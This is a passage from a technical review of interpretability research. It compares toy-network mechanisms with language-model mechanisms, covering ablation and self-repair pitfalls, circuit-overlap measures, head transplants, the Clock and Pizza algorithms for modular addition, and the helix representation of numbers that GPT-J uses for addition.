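| Task | Accuracy without rule training | Accuracy with rule training | Blocking look-up heads, compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 40.2% | 57.9% | More harmful |
| Emphasising an adjective | 7.3% | 10.9% | More harmful |
| Emphasising a verb | 3.5% | 3.4% | About the same |

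The look-up heads mattered on the two tasks that rule training had improved and did not stand out on the third, which had not improved. Three tasks are very few, but we would expect this pattern if the model reused the heads, and would have no obvious reason to expect it if the heads were general-purpose. The gap between toy and natural data is narrower here than with brackets, though, because the rules apply to real sentences and the model had already learned English.

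For some relations, such as punctuation, blocking the look-up heads did not lower accuracy even on the original rule task, so the heads' attention pattern alone was a poor guide to their importance.

### How ablation can mislead

Self-repair can hide reuse. Suppose a bracket head raises the score of the correct word by 2, but when it is removed, a later head restores 1.5. The score then drops by only 0.5. Removing a comparison head that contributes 1 and has no backup lowers the score by 1, so that head looks twice as important even though it normally contributes half as much. Olsson and colleagues say their own ablations measure the marginal effect of removing a head, which is its effect when everything else remains in place.

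Such compensation is common in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, or self-repair, for single heads on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed incomplete self-repair. In Pythia-1B, it occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. Rohweder and colleagues, as described earlier, found more self-repair in toy networks trained on hierarchical data, so the amount of compensation can depend on the training data.

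Ablating a whole group of heads at once makes it less likely that backup heads will hide the group's importance, provided the group includes those backups. But it can also create the opposite error. If two heads back each other up, ablating either one alone has no effect, but a set that happens to contain both will look important. Researchers should try sets of several sizes and check whether the difference between toy-task heads and comparison heads persists.

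The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed output. Suppose a head always writes about 10 in some direction, with a variation of 0.1 that depends on the input. Setting its output to zero removes the 10, so later layers receive a value that never occurred in training. This may do a lot of damage even though the head carries almost no information. Replacing the output with its average keeps the 10 and removes only the variation, so the head would rightly seem unimportant.

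Replacing a head's output with an average can also give misleading results. Suppose another head writes 10 throughout English text and 0 throughout strings of brackets, and later layers use this to tell the two apart. Replacing its output with the average for English changes nothing on English text, so the head seems to have no function there. The average over equal amounts of both is 5, which the head never writes on either. Any comparison between toy and natural data should state which data the averages come from, and ideally reach the same conclusion with more than one replacement value.

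The choice of metric after an ablation also matters. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports the fall in loss over a text, as Olsson and colleagues did, but relies mainly on few-shot accuracy, a model's accuracy when the prompt contains a few worked examples. It compares induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors. It describes these as distinct mechanisms, and the function-vector heads tend to lie slightly deeper in the network. Its ablations indicate that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning.

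This limits what one can infer from the induction score. High-scoring heads may well help a model repeat a character's name in a novel but contribute little when it has to infer from three examples that it should translate into French. Both abilities are called in-context learning, so anyone who claims that a toy mechanism explains "in-context learning" should specify which one they mean. A fair comparison must also account for heads that do both jobs, since removing every induction head could lower few-shot accuracy only because some of them are also function-vector heads.

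### Why overlapping circuits are weak evidence

Researchers sometimes find a separate circuit for each task and count the components or connections the two circuits share, instead of running the ablation on natural data. They usually measure this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared this measure with a more direct test. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, including IOI and addition. One IOI variant had three people instead of two. For each variant, they found the circuit made up of the top 5% of connections in the model and measured its faithfulness on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on the other variant as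 that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap hardly distinguishes these outcomes. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.54 means each shares 70% of its connections with the other, and 0.45 means 62%. Two random circuits of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.03. Anyone who compared the overlap with chance would therefore conclude that all three groups share a mechanism, including the pairs in which neither circuit explains the other variant. The 0.45 is also the median of only seven pairs.

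The failures can be large. One task gives the model a list of objects and boxes, such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and asks what a particular box contains. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for the two positions had an overlap of 0.41. By contrast, circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of variants of a sequence-completion task, which resembles the standard test for induction heads.

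The 136 pairs all compared variants of artificial tasks within language models trained on text. None compared a toy task with ordinary prose, or a toy-trained network with a language model. But if overlap isn't a reliable test of whether two versions of a templated task share a mechanism, it is unlikely to be one for brackets and English, which differ much more.

A circuit that is faithful to both kinds of data can also mislead, because it may contain two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes, they found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The joint circuit was mostly a combination of these two. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only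 to the addition circuit and 55% only to the boxes circuit. A researcher who pooled brackets and English might likewise find a faithful circuit that combines two mechanisms.

A more informative test is to find the circuit on the toy task alone and then measure its faithfulness on natural data, as Hu and colleagues did with whole heads. Interpreting the result requires two other scores. The score of a circuit found on the natural data gives a realistic upper limit, and the score of a circuit from an unrelated toy task shows how well general-purpose components do by themselves.

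### Inserting a mechanism

The converse of ablation is to add a mechanism from a toy task to a network, for example by transplanting trained components, and test whether the network gets better at natural data. Jiang and colleagues took small networks trained on artificial data and copied only their three most sharply focused attention heads into new networks. On several algorithmic tasks, copying these heads helped about as much as copying all the attention layers, or more. Copying the three least focused heads gave almost no benefit.

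On English web text and Wikipedia articles, by contrast, copying only the MLP layers helped more than copying only the attention layers. When Jiang and colleagues copied only the MLP layers, a model needed 42% of the web text to reach its usual loss, compared with 55% when they copied the whole network. The pruning experiment with brackets removed attention heads but left every MLP layer in place, so the bracket heads may be important for English and still account for only part of the benefit of bracket training.

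A transplant can also fail because some of the transplanted layers interfere with the useful ones. Shinnick and colleagues trained a network to copy strings and then taught it to recall items from a list. Its recall accuracy was 18.8% when they started from the whole trained network, and 99.0% when they carried over only the attention layers. The useful mechanism was present in both cases, but the old MLP layers apparently interfered. So a network may have learned something useful for text from toy training even if starting from the whole network doesn't help.

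Researchers can also build a mechanism by hand. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) studied transformers that had to infer an unfamiliar formal language from sample strings in the prompt. The transformers succeeded by using n-gram heads, which are induction heads that match several tokens instead of one. In the text "the red car stopped and the blue car turned, then the red car", an ordinary induction head matches the final "car" with both earlier ones, so it raises the scores of both "stopped" and "turned". A head that matches the last two tokens finds only one earlier "red car", so it raises only the score of "stopped".

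Several architectures trained on ordinary text made better predictions when such heads were built in. The transformer improved the most, with its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) falling by 6.7%. In another architecture, a full set of n-gram heads reduced perplexity four times as much as heads that match a single token, so the longer matches found in the toy setting also help with real text.

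This is good evidence that the mechanism is useful for natural data, but not that ordinary language models use it. If the transformer had already learned perfect n-gram heads from text, adding more should have made little difference. The improvement suggests that it had not learned them fully, or that the built-in heads let it use some of its own heads for other computations. Extra heads might also help regardless of what they do. Inserting the same number of heads that attend to random earlier tokens would test this.

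A further experiment could test whether transformers trained on text use this mechanism as well as benefit from it. Researchers could train one transformer with built-in n-gram heads and another without them, then compare how many induction heads each learns. If text normally leads a transformer to learn this mechanism, the transformer with built-in heads should learn fewer induction heads, and ablating its built-in heads should cause the same kind of damage as ablating the learned induction heads in the other.

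## Addition in small networks and in language models

Addition is a good case for comparing the criteria because researchers have exact formulas for how small networks add and have looked for similar formulas in language models. The small networks learn addition modulo a fixed number $p$ (with $p=12$, the sum of 9 and 5 is 2), while the language models learned ordinary addition from text.

### The Clock algorithm

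Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and concluded that it adds numbers by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock algorithm. It starts by placing each number on a circle:

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$, the circle's frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. The network then finds the point for $a+b$ using the angle-addition identities:

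$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

Finally, it scores every possible answer $c$ by the dot product between this point and the point for $c$:

$$Q_{abc}=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

For example, with $p=12$ and $k=1$, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart. To add 9 and 5, we start with the point for 9 at 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and the point for 5 at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees, the point for 2. The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

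The right answer's neighbours score almost as high as it does, and a larger modulus would make the gap even smaller. Trained networks therefore use several circles with different values of $k$ and add up the scores, because two numbers that are neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another.

The identities multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it copies from one token by an attention weight that can depend on another token.

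### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention, in which the attention layer can only add the two embeddings together. These networks put the numbers on circles too, but they have no attention pattern to multiply with. The Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues proposed for them, uses the midpoint between the two numbers:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

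All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The midpoint for 9 + 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), at 210 degrees. The midpoint for 1 + 1, which has the same sum, is at 30 degrees, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, so the network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

It can do so by doubling the midpoint's angle, which brings the two ends of each line together. The approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ makes this possible without multiplying, and a layer of ReLUs (units that replace negative values with 0) can easily compute absolute values. If the midpoint is $(x,y)$, the network can compute

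$$\alpha=|x|-|y|,\qquad \beta=\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}$$

For 9 + 5 this gives (0.18, 0.35), at 63 degrees, which is close to the 60 degrees of the number 2. Trained networks use a more complicated approximation of the same kind. The resulting score is

$$Q_{abc}\approx\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The factor is 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. For instance, 4 + 10 and 3 + 9 have different sums, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them.

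Using several circles helps here as well. One network that Zhong and colleagues studied had a modulus of 59 and circles with $k=3$ and $k=17$. Two numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite on the first circle, so the factor there is only 0.03. The factor on the second circle is 0.93.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Accuracy doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, because networks of both kinds solve the task perfectly. Zhong and colleagues instead used tests on which the two formulas predict different results, and compared a network with constant attention to one with learned attention.

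Gradient symmetry measures how similarly the score responds to a small change in either input's embedding. A Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so its similarity is 1. In a Clock, the score for $c$ rises fastest when $E_a$ moves towards the point for $c-b$ and $E_b$ moves towards the point for $c-a$. The similarity between these directions is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages 0 over all pairs.

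Distance irrelevance measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. It is the average spread of that score among pairs $(a,b)$ with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts.

They also replaced each network's embeddings with simplified ones that kept only some of the circles.

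| Test | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as expected if the network fails on opposite pairs. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in its output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who considered only the Clock would have found a fairly good fit to the wrong algorithm, because the two formulas differ in a single factor.

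The evidence that the other network is a Clock is less clear. Its gradient symmetry is 33%, and a pure Clock's should be about 0. However, a real network also has connections that the formula leaves out.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention pattern each network kept. Networks that kept little of it mostly behaved like Pizzas, and those that kept more mostly behaved like Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks had to keep more of the pattern to behave like Clocks. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

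These results cover only the networks whose embeddings formed circles. Zhong and colleagues found circles in about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work. So even on a toy task with a known rule, we can't assume that a mechanism found in one network is the one another network will learn.

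### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that if a modulus is the product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders after division by each of those numbers determine the answer. For example, the modulus 12 is 3 × 4. The sum 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 meets both conditions.

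A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that each circle provides an approximate list instead. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a group of numbers, called an approximate coset, that are close together on that circle. These numbers need not be close in ordinary order. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of $k=17$, the numbers next to 0 are 7 and 52. Many wrong answers will be near the right one on a single circle, but few will be near it on all of them.

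They prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Each circle contributes at most 1 to an answer's score. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.5 over every other answer. Earlier studies found three to seven frequencies in comparable trained networks, which fits this result well.

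McCracken and colleagues also replaced first-layer neurons with a fitted wave in $a$ plus a fitted wave in $b$, and many networks stayed at 100% accuracy. Later layers of the transformers were harder to fit and also needed waves in $a+b$. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn the frequencies that produce exact lists.

At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are the same mechanism. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of a search program that store their data differently, and accept that their low-level computations can differ a lot. But the abstract algorithm doesn't specify how a network gets from the positions of $a$ and $b$ to the position of the answer. The Clock and the Pizza differ only in that step, so the abstract algorithm can't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to separate them. It is suitable for predicting how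 many circles a network will learn, but not which sums the network will get wrong after losing some of them.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two kinds of network hardly differ in the details either. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and looked at the neurons' inputs. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance within a group. The points filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas a Clock should produce only the circle around its edge. Across 703 newly trained networks of each type, the neurons also responded most strongly to similar pairs of inputs. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

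This is good evidence that the midpoint dominates in both kinds of network. But Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can depend on features that account for very little of the variance, so the remaining 1% could matter. The similar discs also don't explain why Zhong and colleagues measured a gradient symmetry of 99% in one network and 33% in the other. Learned attention might add a small product of $a$ and $b$ that helps with opposite pairs. A researcher could test this by removing everything outside the disc from the supposed Clock. If the network then failed on opposite pairs, it would depend on the small remainder for a computation that a Pizza doesn't perform.

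### Numbers as a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. As with IOI, the models had learned from natural text but the prompts followed a template.

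They began with how GPT-J represents single numbers. They recorded its activations after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360 and broke them into waves. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the direction of greatest variation was almost a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number $a$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_a^l=C\,B(a)^\top$$

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

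with periods $T=[2,5,10,100]$. The matrix $C$ says how each of the nine terms appears in the activations. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, and they call this combination of one line and four circles a generalised helix. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the period-100 circle distinguish them.

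They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period of 2 showed up in the activations for the numbers 0 to 360 but not when they included 361, although later patching experiments supported it.

To fit the helix, they reduced the activations at each layer to 100 dimensions, used linear regression to find $C$, and mapped the result back to full size. They then tested the fit by activation patching. For example, if the original prompt was 23 + 45 and the altered one was 61 + 45, they ran the model on the altered prompt, replaced the activation at the first number with the helix fit for 23, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 68 rose. They averaged this increase over 100 pairs of prompts, using only problems the model could solve.

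For comparison, they patched in the full original activation, its top nine principal components (the directions of greatest variance), the circles without the line, and a nine-term polynomial. The table shows how much each patch raised the correct answer's score at the best layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
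| $a+b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| $a-23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full activation and the principal components recover 73%. The helix recovers more even though the principal components capture as much of the variance as any nine directions can. The helix also has only eight useful terms, since the sine with period 2 is 0 for every whole number.

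The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. The result on the equation is the most surprising, because solving it only requires repeating $a$. GPT-J must therefore store something about a number that the helix leaves out, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge.

The controls address several common objections to a fitted map. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, while a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no real effect. Removing the helix's directions from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. There is therefore strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

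### From a helix for the sum to the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for $a+b$ fits the activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer. At some layers, patching in this nine-term fit worked better than patching in 27 principal components. They describe four stages in GPT-J:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
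3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, with some help from attention heads.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Several experiments support this division of labour. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers had 95% of the effect of patching all the MLP layers. Fitting a combination of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ to the inputs of the most important neurons (about 1% of the total), then patching in the fitted values, gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. In layers 14 to 18 the neurons relied mostly on the waves in $a$ and $b$, and in later layers mostly on those in $a+b$.

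Kantamneni and Tegmark infer from the helix for $a+b$ that all three models use the Clock algorithm, since computing that helix is the Clock's central step. But the Pizza algorithm also computes a point in the direction of $a+b$, after doubling the midpoint's angle. A table of last digits could produce such a point too, for example by looking up 3 and 5 and writing the point for 8. Patching the helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ tests the values before and after the step where these algorithms differ, but not the step itself.

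Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the angle-addition identities but acknowledge that they, like Nanda and colleagues before them, could not isolate the computation. They cite a study by Yip and colleagues in which the MLP layer of a Pizza network doubled the angle by a form of numerical integration.

Their own account of GPT-J gives some reason to doubt the Clock in the narrower sense. In the Clock that Zhong and colleagues described, attention does the multiplying. In GPT-J, attention mostly moves the two numbers to the same place and the MLP layers combine them, as in a Pizza. This isn't decisive, because GPT-J's heads could keep the two helices in separate directions instead of adding them, and several MLP layers in a row can approximate a product. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that in deeper networks, the disc often became a circle after the first layer,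 so a circle for the sum late in a language model is compatible with a midpoint earlier on.

The test that Zhong and colleagues used on small networks could help distinguish a Pizza from a Clock here. On the circle with period 10, the Pizza's point for the sum should be at a distance of $|\cos(\pi(a-b)/10)|$ from the centre. Both 36 + 37 and 34 + 39 equal 73, but the distance would be 0.95 for the first and 0 for the second. In a Clock, the distance would be the same for both. A helix fitted to $a+b$ can't show this difference, because it assigns the same activation to every pair with the same sum.

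The evidence for the Clock is weakest in Llama3.1-8B. The helix for $a+b$ had less effect there than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses modified or additional algorithms. They suggest its gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of values together, may be responsible. This is a little odd, since the Clock needs multiplication. Their statement that all three models use the Clock is stronger than their evidence for Llama. Other models must differ more. Gemma-2-9B, for example, reads numbers one digit at a time and needs some way to combine the digits.

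A model could add two distances along a line instead of using circles, but this worked poorly when Kantamneni and Tegmark tried it with GPT-J. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and used it to add. For sums below 100, fewer than 20% of the answers were right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Even a tiny error along the line can change the answer, whereas the circles with short periods keep neighbouring numbers well apart.

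### Heuristics and parallel paths

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) describe arithmetic in language models quite differently, calling it a "bag of heuristics" in their title. As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise it, the claim is that models do arithmetic with heuristics that specific neurons implement, not with a definite algorithm. For example, one neuron might respond when the sum ends in about 5, and another when it is between 60 and 80. No single neuron identifies the answer, but more neurons support the right answer than any other.

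Anthropic's researchers also described separate contributions when they traced addition in a Claude model in 2025. One path estimates the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. For 36 + 37, an estimate of "about 70" and a last digit of 3 would together give 73.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in $a+b$ with period 10 and a peak at 5, and the neuron responds when the wave is above 0.8. It will respond to sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. We can describe it as part of a circular representation, as a heuristic about last digits, or as an approximate coset. Similarly, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 contain the last digit, and the line and the period-100 circle contain the approximate size, so a helix for the sum could be the combined output of Anthropic's two paths.

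GPT-J's mistakes fit all of these descriptions. Its wrong answers are 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%, so the last digit is usually right and the size slightly wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry a 1, but errors of −10 were no more common when the sum required a carry. They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the scores for possible answers tend to rise and fall with a period of 10.

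The accounts do make different predictions for individual problems that have the same sum. A Clock takes all of these problems to the same point, so it should tend to get them all right or all wrong. In a Pizza, success should depend on the difference between the two inputs. A table of last digits could have a weak entry for 7 + 8 and a strong one for 6 + 9, with no pattern connecting them. Zhong and colleagues saw the first two patterns in their small networks when they reduced the networks to one circle at a time. Weakening the period-10 circle in a language model and sorting its errors by sum and by input difference would be a fairer test of the accounts than asking which formula fits the neurons best.

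A model may also use several methods at once. Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that compact circuits generally coexist with simpler heuristics in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that the Clock could be one method among several. If so, finding heuristics in a model would not rule out that it also uses the Clock, though the Clock would not explain all of its answers.

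### Circles from word statistics

The toy networks and the language models first looked alike because both contain circles, but a model can acquire circles without learning to add. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show how this happens for the months of the year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model assigns to words using only how often each pair of words occurs close together.

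Let $M$ be a table that records how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. A word-embedding model learns the main eigenvectors of this table, which are patterns that only change in scale when multiplied by $M$. Karkada and colleagues observe that how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. When the entries of $M$ depend only on distance around a cycle, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves.

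Four seasons are enough to show this. Suppose each season has a score of 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0&1\\1&3&1&0\\0&1&3&1\\1&0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $M$ by either (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) triples the vector. Using these two vectors as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the four seasons lie on a circle. Multiplying $M$ by the remaining pattern that separates the seasons, (1, −1, 1, −1), leaves it unchanged. The circle therefore dominates, even though no step of the calculation adds seasons together.

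Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside language models. In the word embeddings, the circle remained even when they deleted all information about which months occur together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to many other kinds of symmetry, with the circle of months as the simplest case.

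For numbers, the closest evidence comes from *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of language model and classical word embeddings. The peaks also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. They persisted when the researchers disrupted the training data in ways that made information about the numbers harder to read from the embeddings. A peak at 10 therefore shows that something about the numbers repeats every 10, but not that the model has a usable circle of last digits.

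The theory of Karkada and colleagues may explain other parts of the helix. For sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years, it predicts a curve made of waves, in which waves with longer periods are stronger. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found that circles with longer periods in GPT-J's helix were mostly larger. But a rule based only on the distance between numbers would not explain why periods of 2, 5 and 10 stand out, so those must have another source, such as the decimal system.

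This weakens the argument from resemblance, but not the patching results, which show that GPT-J uses its circles to add, wherever they came from. The small networks never saw text, so their circles must come from the addition task, while those in a language model could come from word statistics. A model might also have a circle and not compute with it in the obvious way. Feucht and colleagues (2026) report that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. To find the month five months after November, it might compute 11 + 5 = 16 and convert that to April, instead of moving five places round its circle of months.

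### Which criteria the addition case meets

| Criterion | Small networks with constant and learned attention | Small networks and GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Equal accuracy, but different dependence on $a-b$ | Different tasks, and no shared test of dependence on $a-b$ |
| Representations | Circles in both, and nearly the same disc in the first layer | Circles in both, possibly for different reasons |
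| Causal structure | Same abstract algorithm, with the finer steps in dispute | Good evidence for the helices of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, but not for the step between them |
| Reuse of components | Not applicable to separate networks | Not applicable to separate networks |

The causal criterion best supports a shared mechanism between the small networks and GPT-J, but only at a general level. Both represent two numbers as positions on several circles, compute the sum's position on those circles, and choose the answer that fits best. Nobody has yet shown whether GPT-J computes the sum's position by multiplying coordinates, as a Clock does, by taking a midpoint, as a Pizza does, or in some other way.
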